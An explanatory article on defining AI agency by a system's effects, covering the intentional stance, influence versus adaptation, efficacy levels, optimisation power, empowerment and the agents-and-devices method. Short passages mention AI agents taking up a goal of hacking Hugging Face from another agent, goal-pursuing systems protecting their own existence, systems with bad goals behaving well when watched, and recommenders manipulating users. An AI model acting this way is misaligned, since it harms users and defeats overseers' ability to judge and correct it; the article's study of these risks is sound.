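# Defining agency for AI safety by a system's effects on the world

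## What does it mean to define an agent by its effects?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is, loosely, a system that acts in an environment to pursue a goal. Researchers have applied the word to thermostats, robots, game-playing programs and, especially since 2023, language models that can browse the web and run code. They have never agreed on what it covers. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of such systems, traces the term through artificial life, software engineering, reinforcement learning and philosophy without adopting a single definition.

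Many of those definitions describe an agent's internal processes or its parts. Some researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, prefer an effect-based definition. It describes what a system's actions cause, or how the system's behaviour depends on those effects, and allows any internal design.

### Parts and effects

The textbook page *Agents and Environments* defines an agent by its parts, a body and a controller. Sensors in the body turn stimuli such as light or keystrokes into percepts, the controller turns percepts into commands, and actuators turn commands into actions. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of a leading textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) call anything an agent if it can be viewed as "perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors. They later summarize the design as architecture plus program, meaning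 a computing device and the function that runs on it. Other definitions require more of the agent's internals. Barbara Hayes-Roth, at Stanford, required an agent to reason as it chooses its actions, and one philosophical tradition requires beliefs and desires that cause the action.

The components named in definitions of an agent have changed with the technology. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, set out seven definitions from 1995 to 2024. The earliest mentions sensors and effectors. By 2024, one group described agents as "language model-powered entities" that plan and act over many iterations. Taken literally, that would exclude every robot and game-playing program that runs without a language model. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) lists the current components as language models, tools, skills, memory, planners, sandboxes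 and orchestration frameworks.

Requiring an agent to have sensors and effectors excludes very little. Franklin and Graesser (1996) pointed out in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* that if "environment" means whatever supplies input and receives output, then every program senses and acts, so every program is an agent. They wanted a definition that would exclude a payroll program. Theirs describes a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and acts so as to affect "what it senses in the future". Much of what this definition excludes fails the last condition. A payroll program reads the hours worked and prints the cheques, but the cheques do not normally change what it reads next. It also fails the "over time" condition, because it runs once and then lies idle until someone calls it again. A thermostat and a bacterium both meet the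 definition, which Franklin and Graesser accepted because they meant it to cover the broadest class of agents.

That clause about later sensing is already an effect-based condition. Whether a program meets it depends on where the program's output goes, so nobody can check it by inspecting the program alone.

### Why safety researchers look outward

Safety researchers worry about harm that happens in the world. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) observes that the same physical laws hold in every volume of space, yet volumes without humans or other agents are usually far less dangerous. What that difference consists in is an open question. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes two more specific dangers. A system that competently pursues a goal may gather resources or protect its own existence to achieve it, and its behaviour can go badly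 wrong in conditions its designers did not foresee. Neither danger depends on whether the system has a component labelled "planner". A safety rule based on such a component would need rewriting for each new architecture, and a developer could escape it by rearranging the parts.

The insides of a neural network are also hard to read in practice. The mathematician Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI safety* that even the engineers who design current systems often cannot follow a system's reasoning except through its chain of thought, the text it produces while working on a problem. Newer models increasingly reason without any such text. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, after getting that goal from another AI agent rather than a human. Investigators could reconstruct the agents' reasoning because they had readable transcripts.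 Without such transcripts, a definition that depends on beliefs and plans inside the machine becomes very hard to apply.

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026), Kagan, Earp and colleagues object that if observers infer agency only from outward behaviour, a good mimic will pass as an agent. They would instead look at how a system processes information. Their Class I systems map inputs straight to outputs, Class II systems add memory but keep fixed rules, and Class III systems change their own rules as a result of their own activity. Only Class III systems meet their necessary condition for agency. This scheme also has trouble with borderline cases. Kagan and colleagues list the classical on/off thermostat under Class I and the "bang-bang" thermostat under Class II, although "bang-bang" is the control engineer's term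 for on/off switching.

A stronger objection to defining an agent by its effects is that observed results can be a poor guide to capacity. The best poker player at the table may lose through bad luck, and would probably have won with other cards. This is a reason not to judge a system by what it happened to achieve, but we can still ask what it would do in other circumstances, which can also be a question about behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds a warning that is harder to answer: as systems grow more capable, good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals, since a system with bad goals may behave well because it is useful to do so. Levine also notes that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world. We may therefore be able to tell from outward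 evidence that a system is pursuing a goal before we can tell which goal it is.

### Changing the world, and acting because of the change

Talk of "effects" conflates two ideas: how much a system changes the world, and whether it acts as it does because of the changes its actions will cause. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for a research group on causality and AI incentives, call the first influence and the second adaptation. They treat adaptation as the most important mark of a goal-directed agent.

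Influence depends heavily on circumstances. A language model that talks only to its developers has little influence, but it gains a great deal once millions of people can use it. Adaptation concerns how a system's behaviour depends on the consequences of that behaviour. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if its customers responded to prices differently and the firm knew it.

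Something can have a large effect without pursuing a goal, as when a landslide buries a village, or pursue a goal with little effect, as when a mouse goes after a piece of cheese. Franklin and Graesser blurred this distinction. Their phrase "so as to" suggests purpose, but they explain it as meaning that the agent's actions affect its environment, and a system could meet that condition because its output happened to leak back into its input. More recent authors tend to require both properties. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe systems that pursue goals independently and thereby exert "causal influence on the world", and *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) lists directness of impact and goal-directedness as two of its four characteristics of agency.

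Influence matters for safety because it affects how bad the damage could be, while adaptation affects whether precautions will hold. Moving a village out of a landslide's path protects it because the landslide won't change course in response. But a system that acts for the sake of an effect may change what it does to keep getting that effect.

### The intentional stance

Several formal proposals draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett to define acting "because of" an effect without referring to a system's internal make-up, though the phrase suggests motives. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, one traces the flow of energy through the machine. From the design stance, one follows the program, assuming that it works as built. From the intentional stance, one treats the machine as rational, works out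 the best move given the goals of chess and the information available, and predicts that move. This last method requires no knowledge of internal workings. For example, anyone can predict which way a mouse will run if it sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argued that to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity. One objection is that everything then qualifies, even a lectern, since we could predict that it will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett's answer is that we already knew the lectern would stay put, so the supposed belief adds no predictive power. Observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it predicts is an objective fact. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from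 a Cautious Ally*, looks for a further justification in the unity that intentional explanations reveal. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and a purely physiological account would not show what those episodes have in common.

### A sprinkler and a causal model

A description that predicts a system's behavior well in familiar situations may fail in new ones, where safety researchers expect trouble. It is therefore useful to ask what a system would do if its circumstances changed. Decision theory and the study of causation provide the vocabulary for this question, which can be introduced with an example from MacDermott and colleagues, with weather and made-up numbers added.

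Mr Jones has a lawn and a sprinkler. Each morning he checks the weather and decides whether to turn on the sprinkler. His policy is the rule by which he chooses, such as "water on dry mornings", and it may be partly random. A utility function gives each outcome a number. Suppose a green lawn is worth 1 to him and a brown one 0, and running the sprinkler subtracts 0.2. He need not have these numbers in his head. Russell and Norvig likewise say that goals describe how an observer will judge the agent and need not appear inside it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet four consistency conditions behaves as if maximising expected utility, and that those preferences determine the utility function except for its zero point and scale, which are arbitrary.

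A causal model is a set of variables with arrows for direct influence, together with a rule for how each variable responds to the ones that point to it. Here the weather influences the sprinkler (through Mr Jones) and the grass, and the sprinkler influences the grass. Say that on dry days the lawn stays green with probability 0.9 if he waters and 0.3 if he does not. Then on a dry morning

$$EU(\text{water}) = 0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7, \qquad EU(\text{leave off}) = 0.3,$$

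and watering is the better choice.

An intervention sets a variable in the model from outside, rather than observing its value. A neighbour who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the morning is dry, but if she switches it on herself, she learns nothing about the weather. Researchers write $P(\text{grass} \mid do(\text{sprinkler} = \text{on}))$ for the probabilities of the grass's possible states when she switches the sprinkler on, to distinguish them from the probabilities when she only sees it running.

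She could also intervene on a rule rather than a single value. Suppose she replaces the turf with a hardier grass that stays green on dry days with probability 0.9 if watered and 0.8 if not. Watering still yields 0.7, but leaving the sprinkler off now yields 0.8. If Mr Jones knows about the new turf, and the utility function describes him correctly, he stops watering. If she swaps the turf overnight and he never finds out, he has no reason to change his policy.

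A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, if Mr Jones's lawn had been a hardier kind, and he had known it, he would have left the sprinkler off. This counterfactual is about his policy, and it is the evidence that he waters for the sake of the lawn. A sprinkler on a timer could have kept his actual lawn just as green, but it would still have run if the lawn had been the hardier kind.

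### Five test cases

The easiest way to judge a definition of agency is to see how it classifies particular systems. Five systems are useful tests, and all but the last appear in Kenton and colleagues' paper.

- A rock that happens to block a pipe. It is exactly the right size to cut the flow of water, so someone who looked only at results could call it optimal for that purpose, although it got there by accident.
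- A thermostat. It turns a heater on when the room is too cold and off when the room is warm enough. An obvious experiment is to wire its output to an air conditioner instead. One must also decide whether the thermostat's designers belong to the system under test. Russell and Norvig met the same difficulty with a clock whose maker, foreseeing the owner's trip to Australia, had built in the time change: the intelligence, they thought, "seems to belong to the clock's designer".
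- A mouse looking for cheese. It starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse gets a utility of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for missing it.
- A trained policy that no longer learns. In reinforcement learning, developers score a program's actions with a numerical reward and adjust the program towards higher scores. Once training ends they may freeze the result. The frozen policy can still be very good at its task, but all the adjusting lies in the past.
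- A language-model agent with tools. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word or word-fragment in a text. With further training and software that lets it browse the web and write and run code, it can carry out long projects. Its developers may have frozen its parameters too, but it can still pick up facts and instructions from the text in front of it, and that text could include a notice that its actions now have different effects.

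## How do directness and scale of impact enter the definition?

Chan and colleagues, in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, draw no line between agents and everything else. They treat agency as a matter of degree and list four characteristics that tend to raise it, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal when nobody has spelled out how.
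- Directness of impact: the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness: the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning: the degree to which its designers built or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict far ahead.

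The list draws on principal-agent theory from economics. A principal, such as a client, hands a task to an agent, such as a lawyer, without explaining how to do it. The agent's information and incentives differ from the principal's.

### A search engine and a literature review

Suppose a researcher needs a literature review. With a search engine, she types the queries, clicks on the results, reads the papers, follows up their bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system would do all this given only the topic, without step-by-step instructions. It would work towards a finished review and use what it had read to decide what to look for next. Chan and colleagues give WebGPT, an early language model that could search the web, as a partial example. Because nobody would intervene between searches, the researcher wouldn't have to decide which papers are relevant, but she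 would also lose control over that decision.

All four characteristics rise together in this example, so it does not show what directness contributes. A comparison from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel isolates it better. One AI financial adviser can only recommend trades, while another can execute trades worth millions of dollars. Both could run the same model, with the same objective, the same planning and equally loose instructions, but only the second can lose the money before anyone has looked at the trade. Directness therefore depends on how people deploy a system, and specifically on whether someone has a chance to stop an action before it takes effect. A developer can quickly increase it by removing an approval button. It can also be higher than it looks, as when a clerk approves every trade without reading it.

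Chan and colleagues say that autonomy, in the sense of running for a long time without a human operator, corresponds most closely to directness. Yet they say that many factory robots are "autonomous but do not have agency", because the robots stay within the factory and affect only the product they are making. This reason concerns how far the effects reach, which none of the four characteristics measures. It also holds only while nothing goes wrong, since a robot arm can injure a worker. Underspecification could also explain why the robots lack agency, because an engineer has usually programmed a welding robot's every movement.

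They return to scale when they discuss harms. A system that makes low-stakes decisions may do little damage with each one but a great deal in total, and a definition based on single actions would not capture that total. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States.

### Levels of efficacy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include scale explicitly. Their four dimensions of agency are autonomy, goal complexity, generality (the range of tasks a system can handle) and efficacy (the ability to perceive and causally affect an environment). Efficacy depends on how much control the system has within its environment and how much that environment matters to human life.

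They distinguish three kinds of environment. A simulated one has controlled boundaries, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated one the system reaches the outside world only through people. In a physical one it handles material things itself, perhaps irreversibly. Combining these with four degrees of control gives levels from E.0 to E.5:

| Kind of environment | No control (it only observes) | Constrained control | Intermediate control | Comprehensive control |
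|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

A system that only observes gets E.0 in every environment. For all other systems, each step down or to the right in the table raises the level by one. Complete control of a simulated world therefore gets the same E.3 as a few limited actions in the physical one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the levels as a heuristic. They accept that the weights may need adjusting and that speed, scale and reversibility might need separate entries.

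They then profile four systems on scales from 0 to 5: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that can operate a computer; and Waymo's self-driving car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
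| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo has the lowest efficacy of the four, even though it plays better than any human, because it can only change a game of Go. ChatGPT-3.5 ranks above it because people may act on its answers. Claude ranks a level higher still because its tools let it act through other software as well as through its users. A model's profile can change greatly when a developer connects it to new tools, so a regulator who assessed only the model would miss much of the difference.

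The three environments do not cover language-model agents that act directly on real digital systems. An agent that wires money or deletes a database is not in a simulation, needs no human go-between and touches no material object. The adviser that executes trades, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use to show why efficacy matters, therefore has no obvious place in the table. Treating such actions as physical would probably be closest to their intention, since they worry that people cannot simply reset physical environments.

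### Agency as impact

A more radical proposal, "agency as impact", defines agency by impact alone. On this account, an entity is an agent when it influences what people perceive, decide and do, and a greater impact means a higher degree of agency. The proposal rejects definitions based on inner capacities such as reasoning and intention, which would count an alien hermit as an agent even if it spent its life in contemplation on a remote planet and affected nobody. Under agency as impact, an ultrasound machine is an agent when a doctor relies on its images, but not when a second doctor ignores the same images and trusts her own judgement. Even dice are agents if someone throws them to decide where to go.

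This account recognises six channels of impact: setting goals, sensing, evaluating, acting, designing and regulating. If a military commander simply follows an AI system's identification of targets, the system has the higher degree of agency, even though the commander gives the order. This departs from the traditional view that whoever sets the goals is the most influential party.

Defining agency by impact helps identify who or what actually controls a hospital or an air-defence unit, but it is much less useful for predicting whether a precaution will hold. Something can have a large impact without being able to work around a restriction, as when a roll of dice changes someone's life. A storm that empties a city would also count as an agent, because it plays a large part in what people there decide.

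### Optimisation power

Neither the efficacy levels nor the six channels give influence a unit. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed one for systems with preferences. Rank all the possible outcomes by what the system prefers, count those at least as good as the outcome $x$ that it achieved, and compare that count with the total:

$$OP(x) = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}$$

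The result is in bits, and each extra bit means a target half the size. An outcome among the best 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits, because $1{,}024 = 2^{10}$. The second-best of eight outcomes scores $\log_2(8/2) = 2$ bits.

Counting treats every outcome as equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) instead uses default probabilities, the chance of each outcome if the system does nothing or takes some standard action. Two bits then means that an outcome at least this good had a one-in-four chance under the default.

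Take the mouse on the icy floor, and let the default be a mouse that picks a side by tossing a coin. The coin-tosser finds the cheese half the time, so reaching the cheese scores 1 bit and missing it scores 0. A mouse that heads right, where the cheese probably is, finds it with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.7,$$

and so averages 0.7 bits, against 0.5 for the coin-tosser.

Optimisation power measures success by the system's own preferences and leaves out how much of the world has changed. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader imagined an AI whose only aim is that a certain coin should not come up heads on its next flip. About half the outcomes satisfy that aim, so the AI scores about 1 bit. It scores no more if it vaporises the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's energy) to keep checking that the coin is gone,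 even though a safety researcher would care mostly about the sphere.

The measure also leaves out difficulty. Another reader compared two tasks, each with an output of ten million binary digits. In one, no two neighbouring digits may differ. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so a program of a few lines scores 9,999,999 bits. In the other, the digits must make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. That is much harder, yet it scores lower because far more strings qualify. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because people see the short program at once. It would be the harder task for a solver that could only submit guesses and learn whether they passed. The reply is fair, but in making it he concedes that the number measures how rare a result is, not the effort or skill behind it.

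Rank is also a crude summary of preference. The second best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by measuring each outcome's utility from the worst possible one, but this fails because adding an imaginary, terrible outcome that never happens can make the score arbitrarily low. The default probabilities are also a problem because they depend on the setting. As a commenter on that paper observed, a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. Working out what would have happened by default may be most of the difficulty. Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to calculate exact values for most real tasks.

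### Empowerment

A measure called empowerment needs no preferences, because it starts from a system's options. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it with a corkscrew: most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open. Formally, it is the capacity of the channel from a system's actions to what it later senses:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

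Here $A$ is an action or a sequence of actions, and $S'$ is the later state of the system's sensors. $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits that learning the action would provide about the later state. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over the available actions, so it measures what the system could do, not what it usually does. The calculation relies on interventions because otherwise a common cause of the action and the outcome could be mistaken for influence.

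When each action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. A system that can reliably choose among four outcomes has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of empowerment. Extra actions that lead to the same state add nothing. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions that all have the same effect, which has zero empowerment. Salge and colleagues describe a maze in which an agent can move in four directions or stay put. Five steps allow $5^5 = 3{,}125$ sequences, but the agent's empowerment depends only on how many squares it can reach.

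Unreliable actions lower the figure. On a dry floor the mouse can choose left or right and has 1 bit. On the icy floor it slips a quarter of the time, and its empowerment drops to

$$1 - \left(0.25 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.25} + 0.75 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.75}\right) \approx 0.19 \text{ bits}.$$

If someone takes the cheese away, both figures stay the same, because the formula contains no goal.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show why that can mislead. Imagine a housebound patient who must choose between two remote controls. One can turn the wall any of 1,024 colours, which gives her 10 bits of empowerment. The other has four buttons, for heat, light, water and a doctor, and gives her 2. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would hand her the first, even if she had no interest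 in the colour of the wall. The alternative they discuss starts from a list of goals that a person might have. It takes the probability $C_g$ that she would attain each goal $g$ if she pursued it, and combines them as

$$\log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta},$$

where an exponent $\zeta$ above 1 favours reliable attainment over long shots. With four certain goals the second remote scores 2, while the first, which serves none of them, scores minus infinity. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that the ability to attain goals guarantees a minimum of empowerment. No guarantee runs the other way.

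Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using empowerment to assign their levels of control, on a scale from 0 to 1 with boundaries at about one third and two thirds. Empowerment measured in bits isn't capped at 1 (the patient's is 10 bits), so someone would first have to choose a maximum to divide it by. Empowerment may work better as a minimum requirement, which is how *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) uses it. In that paper, a system has no real means of acting if its empowerment is close to zero, counting only the sequences of actions it has the resources to carry out.

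Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimated a related quantity from the text that agents read and write. They measured the influence of an agent's actual choices, rather than the most influence it could have. In one test, agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page of a shopping site before they could administer it. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. The estimate averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid credentials and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. (Average mutual information cannot be negative; the second figure is possible because the method is approximate.) The estimate rose when the agent gained access to much more of the site, although nobody had labelled logging in as important.

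An agent can have a large effect on what happens next on its own screen without having much effect on anything that matters. On one set of web tasks, a Qwen model went to real external sites in 40% of its runs, which raised its estimated empowerment even as it failed the tasks. In a customer-service test, smaller models made up invalid tool calls and received a variety of error messages, which the empowerment estimate counted as influence.

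### A storm and an adviser

A hurricane that flattens a coast has an enormous impact that no human mediates. On Chan and colleagues' list, it scores high on directness and nothing on the other three characteristics. The hurricane seems to be a bigger problem for optimisation power, because anyone can invent a ranking in which flattened towns come first, and relative to that ranking the hurricane scores many bits. Yudkowsky guards against this with two conditions: supposing that a system has preferences must shorten the overall description of events, and no better description may make talk of optimisation unnecessary. The hurricane fails for the same reason as Dennett's lectern. Forecasters predict its path from winds and pressure, and supposing that it wants to hit towns would not improve the forecast. Nobody can calculate the hurricane's empowerment until someone has decided which of its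 movements are actions.

A persuasive adviser, by contrast, acts only through people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel could place it as high as E.4, the same level as the self-driving car, if it had comprehensive control of a mediated environment. Chan and colleagues would have to give it a low score for directness. Song and colleagues list influence over others' beliefs and decisions among the things that empowerment does not capture. This is true of their own tests, but the formula does not exclude such influence. Salge and colleagues mention social status among chimpanzees as something empowerment could cover.

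The measure applies to the adviser if we treat the client's decision as the later state. A client with four options who always takes the recommended one gives the adviser 2 bits, the same as if the adviser chose for her. A client with two options who follows the advice three times in four, whichever option the adviser recommends, gives it 0.19 bits, the same amount the ice gives the mouse. A client who ignores the advice gives the adviser none. On this view, directness depends on how much control a system loses by acting through a human, and a sufficiently persuasive adviser loses none.

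Directness matters for safety because people often treat a human in the loop as a safeguard. Chan and colleagues warn about recommendation systems that use reinforcement learning to raise long-term measures such as engagement. Such a system can improve its score by changing what its users want or believe. The system is then acting on the user too, so her consent to each recommendation is weak protection. A low directness score is reassuring only if the human would sometimes refuse.

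### Who answers for the harm?

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, reject the idea of measuring agency by degree. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and to some other things, in particular social settings, rather than a property of an individual system. Attributing agency to something also makes it accountable, so others may praise or blame it and expect it to give reasons and meet obligations. They therefore consider it incoherent to say that a model's agency is "increasing". They add that this way of talking is convenient for companies, which may later want to blame an opaque neural network for what their products do. They warn that corporations could escape liability through "agency washing" if the law ever treated AI agents as persons.

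Their evidence is a close reading of influential definitions. Six definitions from the 1990s all credit the agent with control over its behaviour, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, includes any element of accountability. They also criticise Chan and colleagues for avoiding a direct definition of agency, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for adopting the assumptions of earlier AI research.

Chan and colleagues anticipated part of this, writing that attributing agency to a system "in no way shifts moral responsibility" from humans. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, and a company can similarly be held responsible for its AI system. They chose the word "agency" to counter the belief that developers fully control what their systems do. They argue that people who assume a machine cannot have agency will fail to notice when they are handing over their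 own agency.

The charge of incoherence depends on what "agency" means. If it includes being answerable to others, a system does not gain agency when a developer removes an approval step. But the system does then act more directly, and Chan and colleagues could make that point without using the word "agency". The charge of convenience is harder to dismiss, because a disclaimer in an academic paper does not bind a company's lawyers. Timaite and Castelle want society to license AI agents for limited purposes and hold someone to account for them, and they note that California has granted and revoked such permission for self-driving cars. A regulator deciding on a licence would still need to know what the car can do before a human can intervene, and how much damage it could cause in that time.

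## When is a system an agent and when is it only a device?

Dennett tests whether a system has beliefs and desires by asking whether supposing them improves our predictions. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this kind of test into a calculation. An observer can describe any system as a device, using a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, or as an agent, using the function it optimises. Orseau and colleagues ask which description better predicts what the system did, and give the answer as a probability.

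### Two ways to predict the same behaviour

The method needs a system with clear boundaries that receives an input and produces an output at each time step. The observer records both sequences and does not look inside the system.

For the device description, the observer doesn't know which rule the system follows, so she averages the predictions of many candidate rules:

$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d\, d(y \mid x)$$

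Here $x$ is the sequence of inputs, $y$ is the sequence of outputs, and $d$ is one candidate rule. The term $d(y \mid x)$ is the probability that this rule would produce those outputs from those inputs. The weight $w_d$ is the rule's plausibility before any observation, and the weights sum to 1. This weighted average is called a mixture.

The agent description takes an extra step, because a goal does not predict an action until someone works out how to achieve it. The observer picks a utility function $u$ and a model of the environment, finds the best actions at each step, and predicts that the system will usually take one of them. An error rate $\epsilon$ allows for mistakes:

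$$\pi_{u,\epsilon}(y_t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1-\epsilon}{|\mathcal{Y}^*_t|} & \text{if } y_t \text{ is one of the best actions} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\epsilon}{|\mathcal{Y}| - |\mathcal{Y}^*_t|} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of available actions and $|\mathcal{Y}^*_t|$ is the number of best ones at step $t$. If two of four actions are tied for best and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, each of the best actions has probability 0.45 and each of the other two has probability 0.05.

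Nobody knows $\epsilon$ in advance, so the observer averages over all values from 0 to 1, treating them as equally likely. If each step has a single best action and the system takes it all $T$ times, the average is

$$\int_0^1 (1-\epsilon)^T\, d\epsilon = \frac{1}{T+1}.$$

Ten best moves out of ten therefore have probability 1/11. Writing $\pi_u$ for the prediction after this averaging, the observer then averages over the candidate goals, each with its own prior weight $w_u$:

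$$M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x)$$

Before seeing any behaviour, she gives the two descriptions a probability of one half each. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent, in which the halves cancel:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid y, x) = \frac{\tfrac12 M_g(y \mid x)}{\tfrac12 M_d(y \mid x) + \tfrac12 M_g(y \mid x)} = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_d(y \mid x) + M_g(y \mid x)}$$

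The two probabilities always add up to 1, even when neither description is any good.

### Four balloons

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a simulated grid with walls, where a yellow triangle could move up, down, left or right. Red, green, blue and magenta balloons sat at fixed positions. They chose the triangle's moves and calculated how well each mixture predicted those moves.

The agent mixture has only four goals, one per balloon, with equal weights. The device mixture's rules choose a move based on what is in the square ahead (a wall, nothing or one of the four balloons) and which way the triangle last moved. That makes $6 \times 4 = 24$ situations and $4^{24}$, or about 280 trillion, rules with no randomness. In effect, the device mixture learns the probability of each move separately for each situation. The first time a situation comes up, every move has probability 1/4. After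 $n$ visits that all led to the same move, that move has probability $(n+1)/(n+4)$.

The results are negative log likelihoods: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that each mixture gave to the observed moves. Lower is better.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
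| Taking a roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Switching from one balloon to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

To turn a row into a probability, take the straight run to the magenta balloon. The device mixture gave those moves a probability of $e^{-18.16}$ and the agent mixture gave them $e^{-11.31}$. The second number is $e^{6.85} \approx 944$ times the first, so

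$$P(\text{agent}) = \frac{944}{944 + 1} \approx 0.999.$$

As a baseline, blind guessing gives every move probability 1/4 and scores $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ per step, or 34.7 for the 25 steps in circles. The device mixture does much better, while the agent mixture does slightly worse, because running in circles is a poor way to reach any of the four balloons. For the 100 random moves, guessing scores 138.6 and beats both mixtures. The formula still gives a probability of 0.92 that the random walker is a device, because it allows only two options, device or agent. A system that deliberately varied its route could get a similar result. Kagan and colleagues mention agents built to explore as many paths as possible, which can perform as well as reward-maximisers with far more varied behaviour.

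The wall-follower is a less clear-cut case than its numbers suggest. The calculation never tested the description that it "wants to avoid walls", because avoiding walls was not among the four goals. Orseau and colleagues admit that this description is tempting, but argue that it becomes less so once we see that a simple turning rule explains everything. The published figures also contain an error, though it doesn't change the wall-follower's classification as a device. The two likelihoods imply odds of $e^{25.46}$ in favour of the device, but the posterior printed with them implies odds of $e^{17.24}$.

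An agent can be inefficient. The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, yet the odds still favored the agent description by nearly 100,000 to 1. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the balloon makes up for the detours.

Agents can also change goals. In one run the triangle seems to head for the magenta balloon, then turns away and goes to the green one. No single goal explains this well, and an agent mixture with fixed goals scores 92.14, far worse than the device mixture's 64.49. Orseau and colleagues therefore let the goal change with probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$, so that switches become less likely over time. This lowers the agent mixture's score to 30.30, making it a far better description than the device mixture. When the goal never changes, allowing for switches adds at most $\ln(t+1)$ to the score, or about 4.6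 after 100 steps.

The error rate is a crude model of imperfect behaviour, because it treats a slightly inferior move and a disastrous one alike. A weak chess player who is trying to win makes mistakes of particular kinds, often because she has overlooked something. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which introduced the measure MEG, derives its model from the principle of maximum entropy instead.

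These were small demonstrations with hand-picked goals, and Orseau and colleagues left open how well their probabilities match human judgements. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried a related ratio in larger settings. They compared the probability of drawing a policy from the near-optimal policies for a random reward function with the probability of drawing it from all policies. They also trained a classifier on the internal activations of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. It could distinguish versions that had received feedback on one word fragment per text from versions that had received feedback on every fragment. The classifier therefore detected a difference in training, which is not enough to show that either version pursues a goal.

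### The thermostat and the Go player

A thermostat is a borderline case because it is about equally simple to describe it as following a rule (start heating if the temperature is below the setting) or as pursuing a goal (keep the temperature close to the setting). In Bennett's version of the goal description, the thermostat closed the switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would raise the temperature. This explanation predicts the same switch movements as the rule.

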